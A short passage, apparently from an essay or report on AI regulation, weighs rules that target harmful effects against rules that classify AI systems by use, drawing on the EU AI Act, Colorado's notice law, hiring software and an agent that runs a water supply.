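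The weakness of a rule about effects is that somebody has to discover and prove the harm. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU Act gives individuals no right to sue under it, although they can rely on other EU laws, and that little information about high-risk systems is public. A rejected job applicant sees only their own rejection, not the pattern across sixty CVs, and may never learn that software was involved. Colorado requires notices and explanations partly to solve this problem, but the law must then define which tools trigger them. Even a rule about effects therefore needs some classification if the people affected are to use it.

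Classifying by use also gives a provider little guidance on what to test before release. That may be tolerable when a court can remedy the harm afterwards by ordering compensation or a new interview. It is much less tolerable for an agent that runs a city's water supply, where a dangerous effect might not be discovered until people are in hospital.
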